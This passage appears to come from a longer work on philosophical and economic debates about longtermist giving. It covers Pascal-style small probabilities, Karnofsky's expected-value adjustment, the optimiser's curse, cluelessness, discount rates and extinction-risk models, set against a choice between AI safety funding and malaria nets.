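Pascal needed only a positive probability that God exists and rewards belief. In the eighteenth century, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use the same argument. The many-gods objection extends his point. For any god who rewards a particular faith, someone can name another who punishes it, and it seems arbitrary to give the first a positive probability and the second none.

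When the stakes are finite, the right bet depends on which god is more likely and by how much, as it did with the two things Yudkowsky's mugger might do. Someone who knows only that both gods are possible can't tell which way to bet.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, calls this the naming game and gives two examples about the human future. In his "time of carols", someone ties up everyone in the future and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. In his "time of Carol", a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time. He thinks the right answer is that both stories are implausible, and that it would be silly to respond by naming a benevolent Darryl. He thinks people who make hopeful claims about the future likewise have to argue that those claims are more plausible than their rivals.

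The objection is weak when one possibility is clearly more likely than its opposite. A smoke alarm might startle someone into falling down the stairs, but it is much more likely to save them from a fire. AI safety work is a less clear case, because people in the field already worry that some of it will backfire.

### Whether 1 per cent is enough

The exchange that led to Thorstad's post began two months earlier. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose a donor has a credence of 99 per cent that 10 billion more people will ever live, and 1 per cent that 10^14 will. The expected number is:

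(0.99 × 10^10) + (0.01 × 10^14) ≈ 10^12

That is about a hundred times the number she thinks most likely. Even if she became 99.9 per cent sure of the smaller future, the expected number would still be about eleven times the most likely one. Chappell concludes that showing the actual stakes are probably low is not enough to show that the expected stakes are low. Someone would have to show that every high-stakes possibility is either vanishingly unlikely or cancelled by an opposite one.

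Chappell was criticising an earlier paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". This hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. The best model fallacy, as Chappell calls it, is to pick the likeliest picture of the future and calculate from that alone.

Thorstad replied in December 2025. He argues that when critics call a claim implausible and poorly supported, longtermists often give it a modest probability and say that this is enough. He calls this the nontrivial probability gambit, and objects that it adds no evidence. Very low probabilities are also common. If a hundred rival stories about the future each have a 1 per cent chance, no probability is left for any other story, and people can invent far more than a hundred, so most must be very improbable. Thorstad says he would readily give the time of carols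 a probability below 10^−100.

### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad collects many objections to longtermism that each remove a few orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist work, a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes". He doesn't expect any single objection to defeat longtermism.

In the billion-dollar choice, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10^14 lives is worth a billion lives in expectation, about 5,600 times as many as malaria nets would save. If the donor thinks one claim the argument needs has only a 1 per cent chance of being true, the advantage falls to 56 times. If she gives a second necessary claim the same chance, the nets do more good in expectation.

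With Bostrom's 10^52 lives, she could make this concession twenty times and still prefer AI work. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom Thorstad quotes, goes further and suggests that people might find a way to double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy, which could produce 2 to the power of a quadrillion of them. A one in a trillion chance of that would outweigh any reduction Thorstad could make to the estimate. But anyone who replies this way is playing the naming game again, and the conclusion now depends on the number with the least support.

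Repeated concessions also matter to people who ignore small probabilities. Multiplying a chance of 1 in 100,000 by 1 per cent six times reduces it to 10^−17, which is below even Monton's threshold.

However, multiplying by 1 per cent each time is only correct if the later claims are just as unlikely once the earlier ones are true. Some of the claims probably make others more likely. A civilisation that had made itself very safe would have much more time to settle other planets, so someone who gives each of these two claims a 1 per cent chance could reasonably give the second a 50 per cent chance if the first is true. The pair would then have a probability of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000, and would remove about two zeroes from the donor's estimate instead of four.

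### Who has to prove what

Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He had used 1 per cent to show how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who thought the true probability negligible. He also rejected Thorstad's view of who has to supply the arguments. People disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and Chappell thinks nobody may assume their own starting point is correct until an opponent proves otherwise. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme. He reads Thorstad as ruling out settlement beyond the solar system for the next two thousand years, and can't imagine being so sure about technology even a few centuries ahead.

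Thorstad explained that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because he has not given readers adequate grounds for them. That reason is honest, but it leaves a gap in his criticism. A donor who reads that the evidence for a hypothesis is inconclusive still doesn't know whether to assign it a probability of 10 per cent or 10^−100, and her choice may depend on the difference.

Another participant, David Mathers, gave better reasons for treating the time of perils differently from the time of carols. The carols story is much more specific, so there are fewer ways for it to come true. People also want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. This is the kind of argument Thorstad asked for, but it falls well short of establishing a probability of 1 per cent.

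In a separate discussion with Chappell, Mathers tried to justify his belief that AI matching human abilities has more than a 1 per cent chance of arriving within a decade. He could point to fast recent progress, but he could find no evidence that reaching human level would take fewer than twenty more jumps as large as the recent ones. He still doubted that the burden of proof fell on his side, because serious people are trying to build such a system.

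Either side can also look overconfident, depending on the question. Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, compared a person who gives the time of perils a 10 per cent chance with one who gives it 10^−20. The second sounds wildly overconfident, but the first must believe that extinction in some distant century, if humanity survives that long, may be almost impossible, which sounds overconfident too.

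Crisford withdrew the objection after finding that the risk need not fall so fast. If the chance of extinction in century *N* is 1 in *N*, from the second century on, the chance of surviving through that century is:

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*N* − 1)/*N* = 1/*N*

The expected number of centuries is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. The expected future can therefore be unlimited without extreme confidence about any one century until very late. But the sum grows very slowly, reaching only about 14 over the first million centuries, so he may have given up too soon. Modest confidence about each century doesn't make the expected future very large unless the population also grows enormously.

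Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and Thorstad is right that someone who uses 1 per cent needs a reason for it. Neither explains how to find the right probability, which leaves the question of what a donor should do with an estimate she doesn't fully trust.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky addressed that problem in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He imagines a man who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who guesses wildly that $1,000 given to medical research would save two lives. If the man takes his guess at face value, he lets the child drown. Karnofsky objects that such calculations give a guess the same weight as a well-tested estimate.

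A website that ranks beers adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three real reviews of 5 stars then scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because it has many more real reviews.

Charities have no equivalent of a review count, so Karnofsky uses a more general form of the same idea. The donor starts with a prior, which describes how much good she would expect an action to do before seeing any estimate of it. Suppose her prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of *s*². She then sees an estimate *e*, whose error is also normal, with a variance of *t*². Her adjusted value is:

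*e* × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²)

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical size of the variation. She takes the estimate almost literally when the error is small and mostly ignores it when the error is large. The result is surprising when the error grows along with the claim, as it might if someone's estimate could easily be either zero or twice the true value. The table assumes that *s* = 1.

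| Estimate (*e*) | Adjusted value if *t* is always 1 | Adjusted value if *t* = *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.01 |

In the last column, the adjusted value falls as the claimed value rises. Karnofsky uses this to answer Pascal's mugger, whose threat deserves less attention the more victims he adds. He also thinks it shows why ordinary caution isn't enough, because a donor who assumes that an estimate is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong will still be swayed by it if the claimed value is large enough.

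Better evidence can make a large claim more credible. If ten independent estimates all equal 10, each with an error of 10, the variance of their average is a tenth that of a single estimate, and the adjusted value rises from about 0.1 to 0.9. With a hundred such estimates, the adjusted value reaches 5. This is a reason to investigate a promising but poorly supported cause before funding or dismissing it.

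Estimates of charities' cost-effectiveness can be wrong by large factors. GiveWell's later post *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that the group had found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of figures on aid. Spreadsheet errors had made one treatment for intestinal worms look about a hundred times as cost-effective as it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in the comments that this is an objection only to calculating expected value badly, not to maximising it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky and now heads Anthropic, thought the objection was more fundamental. He considered maximising expected value a fine goal but often a poor method, because the calculations are too hard to do well.

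### Fat tails

In the billion-dollar choice, Karnofsky's formula can oddly give AI work less value when more lives are at stake. Suppose the donor's prior for what a billion dollars can achieve has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 180,000 lives, the number the nets would save. If the estimate for AI work is a billion lives, with an error whose standard deviation is also a billion, the adjusted value is about 32 lives. If she then learned that the future could hold a hundred times as many people, the estimate and its error would both grow a hundredfold, and the adjusted value would fall to about a third of one life.

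A larger future can't make extinction less worth preventing. The formula implies that it can because it treats the number of future people like a charity's claim about its own impact. A donor should be suspicious of a large estimate of what her money can change, but the size of the future is a separate question with its own evidence.

The normal prior causes much of the trouble, because its thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. It gives a chance of less than 1 in 700 billion to anything more than seven standard deviations above the mean. But some vaccination campaigns in poor countries have saved lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. If most donations differ from the average in cost-effectiveness by about as much as the average itself, a normal prior practically rules out such results.

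With a fat-tailed prior, the chance of a very large value falls more slowly. Suppose a project achieves either its full claimed value, *X*, or nothing, and an analysis supports the claim. Such an analysis would be 100 times as likely to appear if the claim were true as if it were false. The table shows the project's expected value under three priors.

| Claimed value (*X*) | Prior chance 1/*X*² | Prior chance 1/*X* | Prior chance 1/√*X* |
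|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 91 | 770 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 91,000 |

Under the first prior, large claims still deserve less weight than small ones. Under the second, the weight levels off as claims get larger, and under the third, the largest claim gets the most weight. Karnofsky's result therefore depends on whether the prior chance of a benefit falls faster than its size rises. Ord similarly objected that the adjustment should follow the real shape of the distribution and that the one Karnofsky used is wrong for the mugger. But very effective projects are rare, so there is little evidence of that shape.

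Even for ordinary charities, the expected cost of saving a life depends heavily on how widely cost-effectiveness is assumed to vary. Another commenter, David Barry, considered a treatment that one source credited with saving a life for $100, and supposed that this figure came from the top 5 per cent of the range. A donor who knew nothing else should expect to pay about $4,500 a life if the middle 95 per cent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. A reader of *How much do you believe your results* also found that the answer was very sensitive to the assumptions about quality and noise.

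Karnofsky admits that he can't state a prior for charities in general. He relies on intuition, which he thinks draws on more experience than he could write down. He accepts that relying on intuition can become an excuse for believing what one wants. Intuition is also least useful for AI risk, because nobody has lived through enough attempts to save humanity to know how they usually turn out.

### The optimiser's curse

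Even unbiased estimates can mislead when someone uses them to choose the best option. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse. Suppose ten projects are each worth exactly 1, and a donor has an estimate for each with a standard error of 1. If she chooses the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 2.5 on average. If the standard error were only 0.1, it would be about 1.15. So when a list contains both rough and precise estimates, the rough ones are more likely to come top by mistake.

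Errors in AI estimates are more likely to multiply than to add. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction, the best-looking of ten equally good projects will typically look about 35 times better than it is. If the factor is 100, it will look about 1,200 times better. A factor of 100 is plausible, because Greaves and MacAskill's evidence can't distinguish a 1 per cent effect from a 0.01 per cent effect. If donors had chosen AI work from a list of equally uncertain causes, the curse could then account for much of its 5,600-fold advantage.

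According to Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), the optimizer's curse can affect donors even when they think informally, since they are still choosing among uncertain options. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had described a Bayesian adjustment like Karnofsky's as a straightforward solution. Coverage Critic disagrees, because a donor who can't estimate a charity's value reliably will usually find it at least as hard to choose the right prior.

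GiveWell says in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically before it calculates anything, though not as consistently as it would like. That works for bed nets, where it can compare trials and surveys. A donor can also cut her estimate for AI work, but she has no results from earlier work to base the size of the cut on.

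### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another reason to distrust claims of enormous influence, which is that few people can have it. If one person decides the fate of *N* others, at most about one in *N* people can be in that position. Someone who knows nothing else about herself should therefore assign a probability of about 1 in *N* to being that person. Multiplying this by *N* lives gives an expected effect of about one life, so Pascal's mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. Yudkowsky later called this reduction in probability the leverage penalty.

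He also found a problem with the penalty. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers. To overcome a penalty of 1 in 10^14, a person would need evidence as strong as seeing a fair coin land heads 47 times in a row, which is possible to get. But for numbers like those in Yudkowsky's original story, no evidence that a human being could take in would be enough, so the victim would have to go on disbelieving the mugger even after seeing the sky torn open.

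The penalty also applies to AI risk. If the 8 billion people alive now determine whether another 10^14 will ever live, they make up only about 8 in 100,000 of the combined total. The full penalty reduces the expected number of future lives that depend on the present generation to about 8 billion, however large the future might be. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth about 80,000 lives, less than half as many as the nets would save.

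However, evidence could plausibly overcome this penalty. A factor of 12,500 is roughly the odds against a fair coin landing heads fourteen times in a row, and good evidence that humanity can both destroy itself and spread through space might be strong enough to offset it. The penalty also assumes that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, which philosophers dispute. On one rival view, a person is more likely to exist if more people will exist, and this cancels the penalty exactly.

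### Cluelessness

All these adjustments change how much a good result counts, but a donor may not know whether the result will be good. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Small acts affect who meets whom and which children are born, so almost everything we do has huge effects that we can't foresee. Lenman concluded that we are clueless about the overall consequences of our actions.

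Greaves replied in 2016 that many of these effects shouldn't trouble us. Helping someone across the road could lead to the birth of a dictator, but so could walking past. We have no reason to think one more likely than the other, so we can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out. She was more worried about complex cluelessness, where we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Malaria nets save children who may grow up to have families, and a larger population could help or harm economic growth, politics and the environment. AI safety research could make systems safer, or it could make companies confident enough to build dangerous ones sooner.

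So cluelessness is a problem for both of the donor's options. There is still good evidence that nets save lives, but if she counts effects over centuries, those lives may be a small part of the total effect.

Chappell treats cluelessness as one model among several. On some models we know nothing about the long run, while on others good government probably helps and nuclear war probably harms. Almost no model implies the reverse. He argues that if the first group favors neither side, our choice should follow the second, even if we give it low credence. Elsewhere, Chappell observes that we can reasonably expect the inventor of the paperclip to have increased the number of paperclip-shaped objects that will ever exist. He thinks an argument against that would rule out nearly every belief people dispute. The example is less helpful for AI safety research, which could raise or lower the risk,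 whereas making paperclips directly adds to their number.

Anthony DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that cluelessness amounts to an estimate of zero. He thinks that choosing a single precise credence in these cases means favouring some considerations over others for no good reason, and that it is better to leave the credence indeterminate. Suppose a donor gives 1 per cent weight to a view on which AI work reduces the risk by 10 in 100,000. She gives the other 99 per cent to a view on which the effect could be anything from an increase of 5 in 100,000 to a reduction of 5 in 100,000, and she doesn't pick a number within that range. Her overall estimate then runs from an increase of about 4.9 in 100,000 to a reduction of about 5.1. The optimistic view shifts the range slightly, but she still can't say whether the work does good.

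In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why anyone should assign one exact probability to the next object being toothpaste. A range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems natural, and many philosophers would accept one.

Elga thinks that ranges lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone is offered two bets on an event, one after the other. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But someone whose credence ranges from 10 to 80 per cent can consider each bet neither better nor worse than refusing it, so they may turn down both and miss the sure $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person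 would look at the two bets together. That is easy with bets on a bag, but a donor can't list every later choice that might combine with their current one.

A donor without precise credences still has reasons to act. A participant in the discussion of *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* remarked that people don't need to understand the long-run effects of their actions to know that they shouldn't kick puppies. Similarly, the donor might choose nets because she knows they will save children now. That would be a moral reason to give those children priority, but it wouldn't show that nets lead to a better future.

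### Extinction estimates in government policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think the lack of past cases and of a precise model is reason enough to keep AI extinction estimates out of policy. In 2024 they added that nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at making such estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a hundred unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each 0.1 per cent. If none of the disasters happens, that outcome is only about two and a half times as likely under the second forecaster's estimates as under the first's. It would take several hundred such forecasts to distinguish the two clearly, and human extinction can provide only one case. A good record of forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead may not show that someone can estimate the chance of extinction well.

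Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. A law that lets only a few companies release powerful AI models would place a real burden on everyone else, who could fairly ask for a better reason than someone's guess. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

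One reply is Chappell's, who thinks that refusing to assign a probability in effect gives the possibility no weight. This isn't quite fair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to pay for research and early warning systems. But it does apply to the policies they reject. Suppose a restriction would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 8 billion people alive today. By expected value, it is worthwhile if that risk is above:

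10,000 ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion) = 1 in 80,000

A government that accepts these figures and rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 80,000, even if it never states a number. It doesn't need an exact estimate, only a view on whether the risk is above or below that threshold. Both the sceptics and the worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put the risk far above it.

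Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the figure of a tenth is as much a guess as the risk itself. They think concentrating AI in a few companies could make society more fragile, in which case the restriction might add to the danger. This objection is stronger than the one about baseline risk, because a high estimate of the danger doesn't show that a particular law would reduce it.

Their political argument is less decisive because inaction also imposes a risk on people. If companies build a system that might kill everyone, citizens who reasonably find that risk unacceptable have to live with it. A democracy has to decide which group bears the consequences of a mistake, and it can't do that without some view of how likely each mistake is.

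The argument about forecasting skill, unlike the argument about freedom, also applies to a private donor. She can spend a billion dollars on AI research without restricting anyone, but she has no better way than a government to check the probabilities.

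## Discounting distant goods, and how long the future may last

Almost all of the 10^14 lives at stake in the billion-dollar choice would begin centuries or millennia from now. If later lives count for less, or if humanity will probably die out before most of them begin, AI work does far less good than that number suggests, even if the donor trusts the 1 in 100,000 estimate.

### Four reasons to count a later benefit for less

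Someone might have several reasons to prefer £100 today to £100 for her descendants in two centuries. She may care less about a benefit merely because it comes later, which is pure time preference. She may expect her descendants to be richer, so that £100 will do them less good. She may think there is some chance that nobody will be alive to receive it. Or she may doubt that the money will reach them, because a bank could fail or a trustee could steal it.

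Economists often combine such reasons into a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of delay. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, objected that the length of the delay is a poor stand-in for these reasons. Buried nuclear waste, for example, may be more likely to leak in a thousand years than next year, because its containers corrode. In his view, policymakers who think a harm is improbable should adjust for its probability rather than its distance in time.

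The usual formula comes from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who worked on the problem in the 1920s:

discount rate = δ + η × g

- δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference.
- g is the yearly growth in what the average person consumes.
- η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone with twice the income. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

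With δ at 1 per cent, η at 1 and growth of 2 per cent, the discount rate is 3 per cent a year.

The growth term makes sense for money but not for lives. A child who dies in 2300 loses as much as a child who dies today, however rich the world has become. Freeman and Groom (2026) explain in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* that this is why British government guidance has used a rate of 1.5 per cent for health and 3.5 per cent for most other benefits.

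For lives, then, much depends on δ, and even a small δ has large effects over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, one death now weighs as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now (1.01^500 ≈ 145), or about 21,000 deaths 1,000 years from now. The economist Kenneth Arrow noted that policies on nuclear waste hardly discount at all, since they require a very low chance of a leak over ten thousand years. Even a modest rate would give almost no weight to deaths more than a few hundred years away.

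### Whether lateness itself matters

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that, from an impartial point of view, the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey set δ, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted simply for being later, to zero in his main argument. He called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments, and blamed the practice on weak imagination.

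Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit ask the reader to imagine turning twenty-one and learning that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted more dessert. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a single death in Cleopatra's time would have counted for more than 700 million deaths today. Hardly anyone alive now would accept that, and people in the distant future could object in the same way to our discounting their lives. Mogensen writes in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree that δ should be zero.

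One defence of a positive δ is that people demand interest before they will lend, so a government that ignores their impatience seems to override their preferences. But interest rates also reflect growth and risk, and a saver usually weighs her own present against her own future, not one person's death against another's. The people who would lose most from discounting also have no say in it. The blog Healthcare Economist reports that Cowen and Parfit gave a similar answer to the argument that a majority of voters may choose to favour the present.

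Interest may still make it cheaper to compensate future people for a harm than to prevent it, since a dollar invested at 2 per cent above inflation would grow to about $20,000 in 500 years. Parfit replied that this works only for losses that money can make good, which excludes extinction.

A better defence of discounting appeals to special ties. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps each generation may likewise favour itself and the next. Parfit objected that such ties don't justify discounting grave harms. He also objected that people owe something even to complete strangers, whereas a fixed discount rate eventually reduces everyone's weight to almost nothing. Mogensen suggests that philosophers agree on a zero discount rate partly because they have neglected this kind of reason. Even if he is right, special ties give the donor little reason to choose malaria nets, because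 if she lives in London, she may have closer ties to her own great-grandchildren than to a child in the Congo.

The last defence of a positive δ is that setting it at zero would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. In a simple model where all income comes from savings that earn a fixed return for ever, the best policy with δ at zero is to save a share 1 ÷ η of all income, which is 80 per cent if η is 1.25. That rate is absurdly high, but a modest δ does not lower it enough. If savings earn 3 per cent, setting δ at 1 per cent still leaves a savings rate of 53 per cent. Cowen and Parfit thought it more honest to say that there is a limit to the sacrifices anyone must make. People already say this about helping distant strangers, without claiming that strangers' deaths matter less.

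The last two defences are therefore reasons for a donor to put some people first or to keep some money for herself, but not good reasons to believe that a death in 500 years is 145 times less bad than one today.

### What the British government does

The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging public projects, sets discount rates that fall over time. Freeman and Groom reviewed these rates for the Treasury and recommended lower ones in June 2026. The table applies each set of rates to a £1 million benefit arriving in 100 years.

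| Rates | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–100 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 3.5% | 3% | 2.5% | £51,000 |
| Recommended for most projects | 3% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £78,000 |
| Recommended for protection against disasters | 1.5% | 1% | 0.75% | £339,000 |

The Treasury has since said it will cut the main rate to 3 per cent and publish the details with the budget on 28 October 2026, according to the broadcaster WDEZ.

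Pure time preference, δ, accounts for only 0.5 points of the 3 per cent. Freeman and Groom keep it at that level, though they acknowledge that some accounts of welfare set it at zero. They put η at 1.25 and growth at 1.5 per cent, then subtract 0.5 points because people save more when they fear a rare economic disaster. The result is 1.875 per cent. They round this up to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules, then add 1 point because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well.

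Projects that bring benefits in a disaster do the opposite, so Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point from the discount rate instead. Their examples are protection against pandemics, war and large terrorist attacks. Work on AI risk seems to belong in the same group, and the lower rate makes a benefit a century away worth more than four times as much.

They don't recommend any rate beyond 125 years. Small errors in the rate compound over such long periods. Over 1,000 years, for example, a rate of 1 per cent shrinks a benefit about 140 times as much as a rate of 0.5 per cent. They also recommend separate analysis for projects so large that they might change economic growth. Preventing extinction would be such a project, so the donor can't use government discount rates to value it.

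### The chance that nobody will be there

We can discount for the chance of extinction without caring less about later people. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, a benefit due next year has only a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching anyone. A fixed yearly risk therefore works like a fixed discount rate.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used this figure of 0.1 per cent. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* calculates that, if the risk never changes, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000.

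To see how discounting affects the billion-dollar choice, suppose 100 million people are born each year for a million years, or 10^14 in total. The table shows the discounted value of those lives at different yearly rates, and the value of a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them. The rate can represent pure time preference, the risk of extinction, or their sum.

| Yearly rate | Weight of the 10^14 lives | Value of the AI work, in lives |
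|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^14 | 1 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 billion | 1 million |
| 0.5% | 20 billion | 200,000 |
| 1% | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 3% | 3.3 billion | 33,000 |

Nets would save about 180,000 people, so if we count only these future lives for AI work, nets do better when the discount rate is above roughly 0.56 per cent. Discounting for Stern's risk alone leaves AI work well ahead. Adding the Treasury's δ of 0.5 per cent would put nets slightly ahead.

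But nobody knows that the risk is 0.1 per cent. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Suppose the doner finds 0.1 and 0.01 per cent equally credible. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 18 per cent, because the chance is more than a third if the lower figure is right and almost zero if the higher one is. The expected future is about 5,500 years, compared with 1,000 on Stern's figure. Over long periods, the average depends mostly on the lower rate. Freeman and Groom's rates fall over time for a similar reason, though their uncertainty is about economic growth.

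*Extinction risk and longtermism* also distinguishes continuing risks, such as asteroids, from risks that humanity faces only once. If people build a superintelligent AI and survive, they may not have to face that risk again. Building one may also be impossible, in which case the risk never existed. Treating AI as a fixed chance of extinction each year therefore exaggerates how likely it is to kill everyone eventually.

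### Why a high risk may not make safety more valuable

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that great danger to humanity can be a reason to spend less on reducing it, whereas people who believe we are in such danger usually see it as a reason to spend more. He starts from a model by Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let *W* be the expected value of the future. Humanity has a 1 − *r* chance of surviving this century, which brings *v* and leaves the same prospects as before:

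*W* = (1 − *r*) × (*v* + *W*)

Solving this gives *W* = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. Surviving the century is therefore worth *v* + *W*, or *v* ÷ *r*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is:

(*f* × *r*) × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving this one, and survival brings an expected five more centuries. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, the cut adds only 0.02 points, but survival brings an expected 500 more centuries. The expected gain is a tenth of a century in both cases, and removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century.

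A donor who can remove only a fixed amount of risk does less expected good when the total risk is high. Suppose each century brings 10 billion new lives. If the total risk is 0.1 per cent a century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction is worth 100 million lives. If other dangers bring the total to 20 per cent, the same chance is worth 500,000 lives, less than three times what the nets would save. If the money were also a hundred times less effective, the donation would be worth only 5,000 lives, far fewer than the nets would save.

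Thorstad then extends the model to let future centuries be better than this one, as they might be if humanity spreads through space. If it expanded in every direction at a steady speed, the volume it occupied would grow with the cube of time. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of the present century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
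|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | about 50,000 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | about 75 million |

Growth helps far more when the risk is low, because humanity has to survive to enjoy it. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is likely, since demographers expect the world's population to shrink. Lasting safety measures don't help the pessimist's case much either. If the risk is 20 per cent per century and there is no growth, permanently cutting that risk by a tenth is worth only five-ninths of the value of one century.

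Some calculations avoid this result by implicitly assuming that humanity is already safe. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of another paper by Thorstad, they model a reduction in total risk over the whole future, when they should model a reduction in one century's risk. Lowering the risk of extinction over the next billion years by even one in a million would leave humanity with at least a one in a million chance of lasting that long, which requires an average risk below about 1.4 in a million per century.

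### The time of perils

Pessimists can escape Thorstad's result if the time of perils hypothesis is true and the danger is temporary. Suppose that the risk falls to *q* after this century and stays there. Surviving the century is then worth *v* ÷ *q*, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth:

*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *q*

If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in each century afterward, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20 per cent. A higher present risk also makes reducing it more valuable, as pessimists expected. The donor's figure of 10^14 lives is consistent with the lower later risk, because 10^14 lives at 10 billion a century would take about 10,000 centuries.

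The risk must soon fall a long way. The next table again shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

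Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do everything she can to survive it. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a short period of danger. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power, and Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient and united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so uniting them with everyone else would give them at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That is far smaller than the 2,000-fold difference between a risk of 20 per cent and one of 0.01 per cent.

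Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Some economists think pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow for this reason. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. Countries also tend to underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

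Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, and a hostile AI that had taken over the Earth could probably reach Mars.

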